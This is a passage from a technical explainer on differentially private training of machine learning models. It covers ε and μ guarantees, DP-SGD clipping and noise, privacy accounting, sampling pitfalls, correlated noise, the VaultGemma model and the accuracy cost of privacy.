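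Organisations with existing rules for pure ε can also translate them into μ. Kulynych and Honkela recommend dividing ε by five, which is deliberately cautious. For ε = 1 this gives μ = 0.2, whereas matching the two guarantees at a 1% false positive rate would allow μ = 0.4.

Cyffers thinks that the difficulty of interpreting ε has received too much attention, and that this pushes decision-makers towards methods with no guarantee at all. He argues that privacy risk is hard to judge in any units because it depends on the situation. Suppose the survey asks people to pick one of 3,790 emoji instead of "yes" or "no". Reporting the true choice 75% of the time then requires an ε of about 9.3, whereas the coin-flip survey reports the true answer just as often with an ε of 1.1. This is a good reason not to judge a procedure by ε alone, but it is hardly a reason to publish a number that discards most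 of what is known about the procedure. The case for reporting μ is strong for DP-SGD, where it loses almost no information.

### What happens after training, and after more training

DP guarantees still hold after post-processing, which is anything done to the output without going back to the private data. If a hospital publishes a DP model, outsiders can compress it, train it further on their own data or query it a million times, and the limit on membership inference stays the same. An attacker who processes the model and then guesses whether a patient was in the training data is still sorting the possible models into "yes" and "no", and the limit covers every way of sorting them. But if the hospital trains the model again on the same patients, the overall privacy guarantee gets weaker.

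Composition rules are used to calculate the total privacy loss from several analyses. The basic rule adds the ε values and adds the δ values, so two analyses with ε = 1 have a combined ε of at most 2. If each analysis uses a separate part of the data, the combined ε and δ are the largest of the individual values, because each record is used in only one analysis.

Simply adding up the guarantees for each step greatly overstates the privacy loss over many steps. Suppose training takes 100 steps, each with μ = 0.1, which corresponds to ε = 0.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Adding the ε and δ values gives ε = 34 and δ = 0.001, which is practically no guarantee. In Gaussian DP, the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, or ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The Census Bureau's ε of 19.61 was inflated in a similar way, though much less. Terada and colleagues found that the bureau had converted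 the guarantees for people and housing units to ε separately, getting 17.14 and 2.47, and then added them. Combining the two guarantees before converting gives 17.44.

Dong and colleagues also proved that the combined curve of many small steps approaches a Gaussian one, even if the individual steps use another kind of noise. This result is related to the rule that sums of many small random quantities tend towards a bell curve, and it helps explain why μ fits DP-SGD so well.

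Group privacy covers several records at once. If a procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian DP for one record, it satisfies kμ-Gaussian DP for any k records. For a guarantee stated as (ε, δ), ε becomes kε and δ becomes k × e^(kε) × δ, which is much weaker. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a model trained with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for each example, where one user may contribute up to 20 examples. The guarantee for all of that user's data together is ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. An ε of 40 allows probabilities to change by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

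### What counts as one record

The privacy unit is whatever the developer counts as one record, and the same ε can give very different privacy guarantees for different units. The choice is often obvious for photographs, but a language model learns from long streams of text, which the developer has to decide how to divide into records.

| Privacy unit | One record | Outside the guarantee for one record |
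|---|---|---|
| Sequence | A fixed number of consecutive tokens | The rest of a longer document |
| Document | One email, article or web page | Other documents by or about the same person |
| Person | Everything one person contributed | What other people wrote about that person |

Sequences are the easiest unit to implement because DP-SGD normally handles text in pieces of fixed length. Google's language model VaultGemma uses this unit. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that the guarantee then depends on the sequence length, which developers usually choose for other reasons. If μ is 0.5 for sequences of 32 tokens, group privacy gives a passage that fills four sequences only the weaker guarantee of μ = 2.

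The guarantee weakens for larger units of data. If a model has μ = 0.1 for each sequence, which is a strong guarantee, an attacker can identify at most 1.3% of members at a 1% false positive rate. For a document of ten sequences, μ is 1 and the limit rises to 9.2%. For a person who wrote twenty such documents, μ is 20 and the guarantee no longer usefully limits the attacker, although an attack may still fail.

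Published guarantees differ both in ε and in the unit of data they protect. Ponomareva and colleagues report that Facebook used ε = 2 for statistics about its users' movements, protecting one day of one user's data. Google used ε = 8.9 for a Spanish-language model in its phone keyboard, protecting everything on one device. By simple addition, a user who appears in Facebook's data for 30 days has a guarantee of only ε = 60, which is weaker than Google's.

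Using the person as the unit of protection fits most people's idea of privacy best, but it requires knowing who contributed each record, and developers often have no reliable way to find this out for text collected from the web. The guarantee also covers only the data a person contributed. If twenty employees mention a colleague's illness in their emails, removing any one employee's emails leaves nineteen mentions, so a model trained on the emails can reveal the illness without violating anyone's guarantee. The training procedure does not distinguish this from a legitimate general pattern, such as the link between smoking and disease.

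Repetition weakens the guarantee even when the copies appear in unrelated places. If ten web pages contain the same private letter and μ is 0.5 for each page, the guarantee for the letter is μ = 5, which would allow an attacker to detect it 99.6% of the time at a 1% false positive rate. With three copies, it would allow detection 20% of the time. Removing duplicates before training therefore strengthens the protection, though near-copies and quotations are harder to find than exact copies.

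The guarantee also covers only the steps the developer included in the calculation. Ponomareva and colleagues note that papers often leave out the program that splits text into tokens, or the trial runs used to choose training settings, although both may depend on private data. Many developers start with a model trained on public data without DP and apply DP only when they adapt it to private records, which leaves the public data unprotected. Cyffers warns that the public and private data may overlap, in which case the model has already learned from some of the records that the published ε is supposed to protect.

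## Clipping gradients and adding noise

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the standard way to train a neural network with a DP guarantee. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) limits each record's influence at every step of training. The simpler alternative, training the network normally and adding noise to the finished weights, would require knowing how much one record can change those weights. The paper points out that there is generally no useful limit on this for neural networks, and that enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model.

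An ordinary training step takes a batch of records, calculates the gradient of their average loss and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. (The gradient here describes the effect of changing the weights, not the pixels.) DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each record:

```
repeat T times:
    batch = include each of the n records with probability q = B/n
    for each record i in the batch:
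        g[i] = gradient of the loss on record i
        g[i] = g[i] × min(1, C / length of g[i])
    total = sum of all g[i] + Gaussian noise of scale σC
    weights = weights − η × total / B
```

B is the target batch size, and the actual number of records varies around it. C is the clipping norm, the maximum length of a clipped gradient. The noise multiplier σ sets the amount of noise relative to C, and the learning rate η sets how far the weights move.

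### One step by hand

Suppose a model has two weights, C is 5, σ is 1, and the batch contains four records.

| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 2.2 | (−2, 1) |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 2.2 | (2, 1) |
| 4 | (12, 16) | 20 | (3, 4) |

Clipping shortens the fourth gradient to a quarter of its length and keeps its direction. The clipped gradients add up to (4, 8). The algorithm then draws noise with a standard deviation of 5 for each weight, say −6 and 2, which makes the total (−2, 10). Dividing by a target batch size of 4 gives (−0.5, 2.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.05 and the second falls by 0.25.

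If record 4 were left out, the sum before noise would be (1, 4), which is 5 away from (4, 8). Without clipping, the record would have moved the sum by 20, and another record might have moved it by 2,000, so no amount of noise chosen in advance would be certain to be enough. Clipping ensures that no record can move the sum by more than C.

The noise hides this remaining influence. Its standard deviation is σC, and one record can change the sum by at most C, so the step has μ = 1/σ, which is 1 here, against an attacker who knows that record 4 would be in this batch. The clipping norm C cancels out, so it doesn't affect the guarantee. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) write in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* that a smaller C gives stronger privacy, but this is true only if the noise stays the same when C changes, and in DP-SGD the noise shrinks with C.

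The clipping norm C affects accuracy. If C is much larger than most gradients, the noise obscures them, and if C is very small, clipping distorts their average. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest training without noise at several values of C and choosing the smallest that lowers accuracy only slightly. The learning rate η then needs adjusting, because when nearly all gradients have norms above C, halving C and doubling η leaves the step unchanged.

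### Adding up the loss over thousands of steps

Random sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee because most steps do not use a given record, and the attacker does not know which ones do. Poisson sampling includes each record in a batch independently with probability q. If q is 0.01, a step that would have an ε of 0.1 for a record certain to be in the batch has an ε of about 0.001 with sampling. The benefit is smaller when there is little noise. With the same q, an ε of 5 falls only to about 0.9.

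A privacy accountant is a program that calculates the privacy guarantee for the whole training run. It starts from the privacy loss of an outcome, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability with a given record in the training data to its probability without that record. The loss at each step depends on the noise drawn. Losses add up over successive steps, but large losses are rare and seldom occur together.

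Abadi and colleagues' accountant therefore works with averages. For a range of values of k, it calculates the logarithm of the average of e^(k × loss) for one step. These logarithms can simply be added across steps to give a total A(k), and the run then satisfies DP with

ε = (A(k) + ln(1/δ)) / k.

The accountant tries many values of k and reports the smallest ε.

Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. When q is small and σ is large, each step adds roughly q²k(k + 1)/(2σ²), so over 10,000 steps A(k) is about 0.031 × k(k + 1). The best k is 19, which gives ε = (11.9 + 11.5)/19 ≈ 1.23. Their more exact calculation gives 1.26, whereas the best earlier general rule gave 9.34 for the same training run.

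The example also shows how much the guarantee depends on random sampling. Each record is in about 100 of the 10,000 batches. If the attacker knew which 100, the total μ would be √100 × 1/4 = 2.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 13.

Newer accountants track the whole distribution of losses instead of a set of averages. Ponomareva and colleagues compare the two approaches for a million records, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The newer method lowers ε from 1.2 to 0.59 for one pass through the data, but only from 4.95 to 4.62 for 100 passes.

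All these calculations assume that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, although most attackers see only the finished model. Ponomareva and colleagues expected better accounting to show that DP models are more private than current figures suggest. However, *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that keeping the intermediate steps secret does not improve the guarantee in general, so any improvement would need further assumptions about the model or its loss.

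### Large batches

In the example worked by hand, the noise was strong enough to push the first weight in the wrong direction. A larger batch reduces this problem because the noise on the sum is σC whatever the batch size B, so the noise on the average is σC/B. With σ and C both equal to 1, that is 0.004 for a batch of 250 and 0.000004 for a batch of 250,000. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, call this quantity the noise-batch ratio and find it a better guide than σ alone to how well a model learns.

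The larger batch requires a thousand times as many gradients per step. In ordinary training, a developer can compensate by taking fewer steps, because up to a point, one step with a large batch makes about as much progress as many steps with small ones. This works less well with DP, because the batch size also determines how much noise each step has.

The larger batch also weakens privacy if σ stays the same, because each record is a thousand times as likely to be used in any given step. Keeping ε fixed therefore requires a larger σ. The increase is slight until the batch size B reaches roughly n × √(ε/T), where n is the number of records and T the number of steps, so up to that limit the developer gets nearly the full reduction in noise. For 10 million records, 10,000 steps and ε = 4, the limit is about 200,000, so a batch of 250,000 is slightly too large to get the full benefit. Beyond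 the limit, σ has to grow almost in proportion to B, and the ratio σC/B hardly falls. Reducing the noise further then requires more records, a larger ε or fewer steps.

McKenna and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models with up to 778 million weights. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, extra computation helped little beyond about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, at which point the best model had 114 million weights. They estimate that training a billion-weight model well would take data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. They also cite an estimate that, without DP, two billion examples are enough to train a model with 20 billion weights.

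Calculating a separate gradient for each record also makes each step slower and uses more memory. Ordinary software calculates one combined gradient for the whole batch, which suits graphics processors. Simple implementations of DP-SGD handle the records one at a time and can be orders of magnitude slower. Better ones calculate only the length of each record's gradient, use the lengths to reweight the losses, and then calculate the combined gradient as usual. Ponomareva and colleagues report that DP training in JAX, Google's numerical computing library, took 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as ordinary training. If a batch does not fit in memory, the software can process it in pieces, add up the clipped gradients and add the noise once at the end.

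### Shuffling instead of sampling

Most training software shuffles the records, cuts the shuffled list into batches of equal size and works through them in order, rather than using Poisson sampling. This avoids random access to a dataset too large for memory, and many programs and chips run faster when every batch is the same size. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) adds that shuffling lets developers add DP to their existing training code without rewriting it.

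Developers then often calculate ε as though they had used Poisson sampling. The practice goes back to Abadi and colleagues, who said they shuffled the data for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. Many researchers supposed the difference was negligible.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* that the difference in ε between Poisson sampling and shuffling can be large. For a single pass of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. The shuffling figure is almost the same as for batches in a fixed order that the attacker knows. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling and above 0.26 with shuffling. The ratio is still large, but it matters less because both guarantees are strong.

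Shuffling does worse than Poisson sampling because its batches have a fixed size. A batch of 250 that contains the target record has room for only 249 others. If the other records all push the weights strongly in one direction, the target's batch pushes slightly less than the rest, which helps the attacker identify it. With Poisson sampling, one record's presence doesn't affect which others are in the batch.

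Chua and colleagues chose these gradients to be as revealing as possible, and ordinary training data may reveal much less. But a DP guarantee is supposed to hold for any data, so a developer who shuffles and reports ε = 1.96 is making a false claim.

In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues extended the analysis to several passes through the data and offered a practical way to implement Poisson sampling. They set a maximum batch size somewhat above the target. If a random batch exceeds the maximum, the software discards the excess records at random, and if it falls short, the software adds dummy records with zero weight. The privacy accounting allows for this slight departure from pure Poisson sampling. For the same σ, models trained with shuffling and Poisson sampling were about equally accurate. When the researchers chose σ to achieve the same small ε, shuffling produced less accurate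 models, even though they used optimistic figures for its privacy. Poisson sampling therefore reduces accuracy little or not at all, but it requires extra engineering. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (August 2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still shuffle.

### Uncounted training runs

Developers usually try many learning rates, clipping norms and batch sizes before the final training run, and published privacy guarantees often do not account for these trials. If developers compare the settings on private data, their choice depends on that data and can reveal something about it. Ponomareva and colleagues mention an experiment in which the settings chosen for a small classifier revealed information about unusual records.

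Adding up the guarantees of all the runs gives a valid total, but a higher one than necessary. The total is much lower if the developer draws the number of runs at random and releases only the best model. Even so, *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) finds that ε may double or triple, and suggests reporting it both with and without the privacy loss from tuning. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) constructs a case in which revealing only the best run loses almost as much privacy as the known limit allows. Developers can avoid the privacy loss from tuning by choosing their settings on similar public data, if they have any.

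### Mistakes in clipping and noise

Ordinary training sometimes uses clipping for stability, and clipping the batch's average gradient is enough for that purpose. A developer who reuses that code for DP-SGD gets almost no protection. In the four-record example, the average before clipping is (3.25, 5), which clipping shortens to (2.7, 4.2). Without record 4, the sum is (1, 4), and dividing by 4 gives (0.25, 1). Record 4 therefore changes the clipped average by about 4, whereas clipping each gradient separately limits the change to C/B, or 1.25. In a batch of 250,000, the change could be several hundred thousand times the limit.

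Some software saves memory by clipping the average gradient of a small group of records. Each group then counts as one clipped gradient, so splitting a batch into groups of ten makes the noise ten times as large relative to the number of clipped gradients. One record can also reverse its group's average gradient, which changes the sum by up to 2C instead of C, and the privacy accounting has to allow for this.

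Other mistakes can invalidate the guarantee even if the clipping code is correct:

- **Confusing the two measures of noise.** Some papers use σ for the noise multiplier and others for the actual standard deviation, σC. If C is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, the multiplier is 0.5. Entering 2 in the accountant would make training look far more private than it is.
- **Leaving some weights without noise.** Language models store a row of weights for each token, and a batch produces gradients only for the tokens it contains. Efficient software may skip the other rows entirely. If it also skips their noise, anyone who sees the update can tell which tokens were in the batch.
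- **Letting records affect one another's gradients.** Batch normalisation, a common component of image classifiers, rescales each example using averages over the whole batch. One record can then change every other record's gradient, and clipping them separately no longer limits its influence to C.
- **Dividing by the actual batch size.** The algorithm has to divide by the target B. The actual size depends on whether a given record is in the batch, and dividing by it would let that record change the weight given to all the others.

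Shared software can prevent some of these errors. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) describes a Google library with tested code for clipping, noise, batches and privacy accounting. Google used parts of it to train VaultGemma.

### Noise that cancels earlier noise

The need for random sampling is a serious obstacle for models that learn from data on people's phones, because the developer cannot control which phones are available at a given moment. Correlated-noise training gives a strong privacy guarantee without random sampling. Records can be used in any order, provided that each is used a limited number of times and that enough steps pass between uses.

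The method relies on the fact that the weights at any point in training depend on the sum of all the gradients so far. In DP-SGD each step adds fresh noise, which accumulates in that sum. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, explain how later steps can remove part of the noise that earlier steps added. In the simplest version, the algorithm draws a new noise vector z at every step t and adds

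z(t) − λ × z(t − 1)

to the clipped gradient, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 this is ordinary DP-SGD without the sampling. With λ = 0.99, each step removes 99% of the noise vector drawn in the step before, so only 1% of each old vector remains in the sum.

Because of this cancellation, an attacker who sees later steps can use them to estimate the noise in an earlier one, so the algorithm has to start with more noise. To keep the same privacy guarantee, the standard deviation of z has to rise by a factor of about 1/√(1 − λ²), which is 7.1 for λ = 0.99.

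Over 10,000 steps, adding more noise to each step is worthwhile because much of it cancels in the final sum. Suppose each record is used once and independent noise has a standard deviation of 1 per step. The noise in the final sum then has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. With λ = 0.99, each step has about ten times as much noise, but the standard deviation in the final sum is only about 10. In general, if λ is 1 − 1/√T, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to √T instead of T, and more elaborate patterns of cancellation reduce it further. In a 40-step simulation by Pillutla and colleagues, correlated noise raised the typical error in a single gradient from 1.10 to 1.70 but reduced the typical error in the running sum from 6.02 to 2.34.

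These comparisons are with DP-SGD without random sampling. Where proper sampling is possible, DP-SGD needs less noise, and the advantage of correlated noise shrinks or disappears. Ponomareva and colleagues report that correlated noise beat DP-SGD in some settings even with such sampling. They also report that a later version, which cancels noise only between nearby steps, may match or beat earlier methods on phones and in data centres. Google has used correlated noise for the language models in its phone keyboard, Gboard.

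The more elaborate patterns need access to many earlier noise vectors, each as large as the model, which is a problem for large models. *DP-λCGD* (2026) goes back to cancelling only the previous step's noise and uses essentially the same amount of memory as DP-SGD. In its experiments, the method improved on DP-SGD and was competitive with versions that use many more past steps.

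## The accuracy lost to privacy

A model trained with DP-SGD is usually less accurate than one trained normally on the same data. Clipping the gradients and adding noise both reduce accuracy. Some accuracy would be lost under any DP procedure, because a model can learn some rare cases only by memorising them, and DP limits memorisation.

Clipping can change the direction of a training step as well as its length. Suppose a batch contains 90 ordinary records that each push a certain weight down by 1, and 10 unusual records that each push it up by 15. Without clipping, the total upward push is 150 and the total downward push is 90, so the weight moves up. With a clipping norm of 5, the unusual records can push the weight up by at most 50 in total, so it moves down. The records a model gets most wrong tend to have the largest gradients, so clipping reduces their influence the most.

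Noise has the opposite bias and does the least harm to patterns that many records share. The gradients of thousands of similar records add up to a total that exceeds the noise, but those of a handful may not.

The link with memorisation goes back to Vitaly Feldman, who argued in 2020 that a model has to memorise some training labels, including those of outliers, to get close to the best possible accuracy. For example, a collection of bird photographs might contain only one picture of a rare species. A model can't learn the bird's name from the other pictures, so unless it memorises this picture's label, it will get later photographs of the species wrong. If hundreds of species are this rare, these errors noticeably lower the model's overall accuracy.

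The definition of DP limits how much a model can learn from a single photograph of a rare bird. Suppose that a model trained without the photograph names the species correctly 5% of the time. If δ is negligible, adding the photograph can raise that probability to at most e^ε × 5%, which is 14% for ε = 1 and 37% for ε = 2. No algorithm with the same privacy guarantee can exceed this limit. With five photographs of the species, group privacy raises the limit for ε = 1 to 99%. At ε = 8, the limit for a single photograph is already above 99.9%, so if a model trained at ε = 8 still fails on rare birds, the cause is clipping and noise.

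### Who bears the loss

Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that DP training reduces accuracy more for small classes than for large ones. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why. In its model, every example combines a signal common to its whole class with a random pattern whose statistics depend on the class. A network can classify most examples from the signal, but for unusual ones it may have to rely on patterns it memorised from individual training examples. The clipping and noise used in DP training suppress these memorised patterns.

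Zhang, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error for all data and another for unusual examples, and the limit for unusual examples rises faster as the noise increases. Comparing two upper limits does not prove that the errors differ, so the experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers ranked the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by how much each one added to the variation within its class. Models trained without DP were about equally accurate on typical and unusual images, but models trained with DP at ε = 8 were markedly less accurate on the unusual ones. The batches contained only 256 images, which is very few for DP-SGD, so better-tuned training would probably lose less accuracy.

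The people who lose the most accuracy to DP may also be the ones who most need its protection. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models trained without DP. In that audit, membership inference barely beat guessing on average but was almost perfect for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

### Why private training favours small models

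Developers who plan a large training run use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many small runs that predict the loss of a bigger one. The number of arithmetic operations in a run is roughly

6 × weights × tokens per sequence × sequences per batch × steps.

With a fixed number of operations, halving the size of the model allows a batch twice as large. In ordinary training, larger batches soon stop making up for the smaller model. With DP, the exchange remains worthwhile for much longer, because larger batches also reduce the noise that DP adds to the average gradient.

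McKenna and colleagues measured the trade-off by training models to fill in missing words. They tested seven model sizes, from 4.5 million to 778 million weights, at 18 levels of noise. They used batches of 1,024 instead of the enormous batches that DP calls for, and added as little noise as a much larger batch would have had. They then calculated which combinations of ε, batch size and dataset size would produce that noise. This saves a great deal of computation but may understate the benefit of large batches.

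When training uses 10²² operations, the best model has about 100 million weights with differential privacy and about 10 billion without it. The usual rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens of text per weight. McKenna and colleagues found that for ε between 1 and 10, good values usually lie between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per weight. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the appropriate training plan was closer to the one for ε = 1 than to ordinary practice.

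Choosing model and batch sizes without accounting for privacy wastes computation. For data from 10 million people and 10¹⁹ operations, the ordinary scaling laws recommend roughly a model with 335 million weights and batches of 1,295, but this plan performed very poorly at most values of ε. Two other plans used smaller models and larger batches. A plan chosen with the scaling laws for private training did about as well as the best of these three with a fifth of the operations.

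### VaultGemma

Google used these laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that it released in September 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) first refitted the laws, using seven training runs for each combination of model size and noise to estimate the best learning rate. The model's final loss was within 1% of their prediction.

| Setting | VaultGemma |
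|---|---|
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens, mostly English |
| Privacy unit | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Average batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Hardware | 2,048 of Google's own AI chips |

Multiplying the batch size by the number of steps and the sequence length gives 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data and 53,000 tokens per weight. The batches had to be so large because of the noise. Each of the billion weights receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping norm. Across all the weights, the noise vector is as long as the sum of 19,000 clipped gradients that all point the same way, so it would have been far larger than the summed gradients from a batch of 1,000 sequences.

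Short sequences also helped because each one took less computation, which allowed bigger batches. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues cut theirs to 1,024 tokens for this reason.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Random guessing | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
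|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.78 | 51.10 | 71.34 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.09 | 47.91 | 61.04 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.16 | not given | 49.28 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | about 0 | 11.24 | 6.00 | 39.75 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), who announced the model on Google's research blog, compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The comparison seems fair, if slightly generous given the HellaSwag score. The gap to Gemma 3 is widest on TriviaQA, which tests recall of particular facts, so one would expect a limit on memorisation to hurt most there.

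Part of the accuracy gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design rather than from privacy. VaultGemma uses the architecture and training data of the older Gemma 2.

VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 treats each copy of a document as a separate record, and Google's sampling could put the same document into the training data up to seven times, though fewer than three was typical. For a sequence that occurs seven times, group privacy gives only ε = 14 and δ = 0.0009. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence. This is a reasonable summary of how the model should behave, but an ε of 2 still lets one sequence multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 7.4.

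VaultGemma was the largest open model trained from scratch with DP when it was released, and it may still be. Google used it as its example of DP at production scale in a June conference talk, Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (2026). It was also the privately pretrained model in a September 2026 study of factual errors.

### Facts that private models fail to learn

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles and had them write the articles. Another language model then split each one into separate claims and checked them against the real article.

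| Correct claims (%) | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI | 43.2 | 27.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 |
| Recent science articles | 39.5 | 39.1 | 50.4 | 50.3 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 17.6 | 26.6 | 28.7 |

Gemma 2 2B learned from the same mixture of data as VaultGemma but has twice as many weights. On the science set, VaultGemma did only as well as GPT-2, even though the articles were added to Wikipedia after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably seen them and GPT-2 could not have. The automatic checker often disagreed with human judges about whether an article supported a claim, so small differences in score mean little, but VaultGemma scored below every other Gemma model on all three sets.

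When these private models were missing a fact, they wrote something false instead of saying less. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more of the possible next words, including wrong ones. In the models they fine-tuned, it took more words to cover 90% of the probability with DP than without it, and the number grew as ε got smaller.

They also tested how often a fact must recur before a model learns it. They trained the original GPT-2 further on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes through the data. Without DP, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass before the model learned it, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency.

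Group privacy allows a model to learn something that 60 records have in common, so the definition of DP cannot explain this failure, and the algorithm must be the cause. These thresholds probably depend heavily on dataset and batch size, because VaultGemma did learn some facts at ε = 2, with batches of half a million sequences.

### Starting from a public model

The usual way to avoid most of the loss is to train a model on public data without DP and then fine-tune it on the private records with DP-SGD. The model has already learned to detect edges and shapes, or learned grammar, from the public data, so it only needs the private records to learn what is specific to the task. This takes fewer steps, and therefore less noise for the same ε.

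Pretraining on other data can greatly reduce the accuracy lost to privacy. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) compares results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best DP models trained on ImageNet alone reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8. A DP model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about the same as the best non-private model trained only on ImageNet. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that researchers had fine-tuned the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with DP and only modest losses in accuracy.

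Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini nevertheless object to calling a model private when only its fine-tuning used DP. They argue mainly that publicly accessible data may still be sensitive. People post contact details for one purpose and do not expect a model to repeat them for another, and some personal information reaches the web by accident or through somebody else. DP fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data. If the model reveals a person's address from that data, the developer can only answer that it chose to protect a different part of the data. They fear that such cases will damage trust in other uses of DP, such as in a census.

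They have two further objections:

- **The tests are too easy.** Every category in CIFAR-10 also exists in ImageNet, so a model that moves from one to the other has little left to learn from the "private" images. Truly sensitive data may look quite unlike the web. One large image model trained on web data scored 59.6% on a medical test without fine-tuning, only slightly better than guessing.
- **Large models run in data centres.** A user who could have kept their messages on their phone has to send them to a company instead. DP limits what the finished model reveals about its training data, but it does not stop the company from reading what users send.

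They suggest pretraining on carefully curated sources such as Wikipedia or on data whose owners have agreed to this use, and testing on data that is actually sensitive.

One reply is to claim only that DP protects the fine-tuning data. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model with DP adds almost no risk for its own patients, and anything the model memorised from the web was there before fine-tuning. Sinha takes a similar position, describing the aim as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction. This answers the objection that the guarantee is meaningless, but it does not protect the people whose details are on the web.

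In VaultGemma, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues accept the objection that private fine-tuning alone can create a false sense of security, and apply DP to pretraining as well. The model's benchmark scores show how much this currently reduces accuracy. The guarantee still covers individual text sequences rather than people, so someone whose address appears on many pages is poorly protected.

### How much of fine-tuning survives

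Experiments can partly settle whether the tests are too easy, and recent results are mixed. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a public model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. GPT-J's original training data ends in 2020, so they tested it on newer articles from that set to avoid overlap.

| Correct claims (%) | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP, ε = 16 | DP, ε = 8 |
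|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles on AI | 32.9 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Science articles | 52.1 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |

On the AI articles, which describe products that did not exist in 2020, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. DP fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 points at ε = 16 and gave no gain at ε = 8. On science, where GPT-J already knew many of the concepts, DP fine-tuning kept about a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. This difference fits the prediction that DP fine-tuning does worse when the private data is new to the model. DP fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J had already learned.

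Ustaomeroglu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using student essays that contain real personal details and medical cases with invented patient identifiers added. They measured how well an attacker could distinguish details in the training data from details that were not. DP reduced the attacker's success to the level of an untrained model only when most of the gain from fine-tuning was lost.

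An alternative method, called TRAP, splits the records in half and trains a reference model on one half. The main model trains on the other half and is penalised for every token to which it gives a higher probability than the reference model does. Patterns found in both halves raise the probabilities in both models, so the penalty falls mainly on details specific to one record. TRAP removed most of the memorisation with little loss of accuracy.

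This comparison is less fair to DP than it appears. TRAP has no formal guarantee, and the researchers did not test it against an adaptive attack. They varied the privacy budget for DP but not the batch size, which strongly affects DP-SGD, and their datasets were small. However, many organisations also have small datasets, so the result gives them good reason to be cautious about DP.

Catal and colleagues report the opposite for models that write computer code. They fine-tuned six public models, with 1.3 billion to 13 billion weights, at ε = 0.1, 1 and 10. Memorisation fell substantially, while the models' ability to write working code stayed the same or improved. However, the models could already write code, and the private data came from only 25 software projects, so a model that learned almost nothing from those projects would also keep its ability. The result is good evidence that DP fine-tuning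 does not harm this ability, but weaker evidence that models learn much from the private data.

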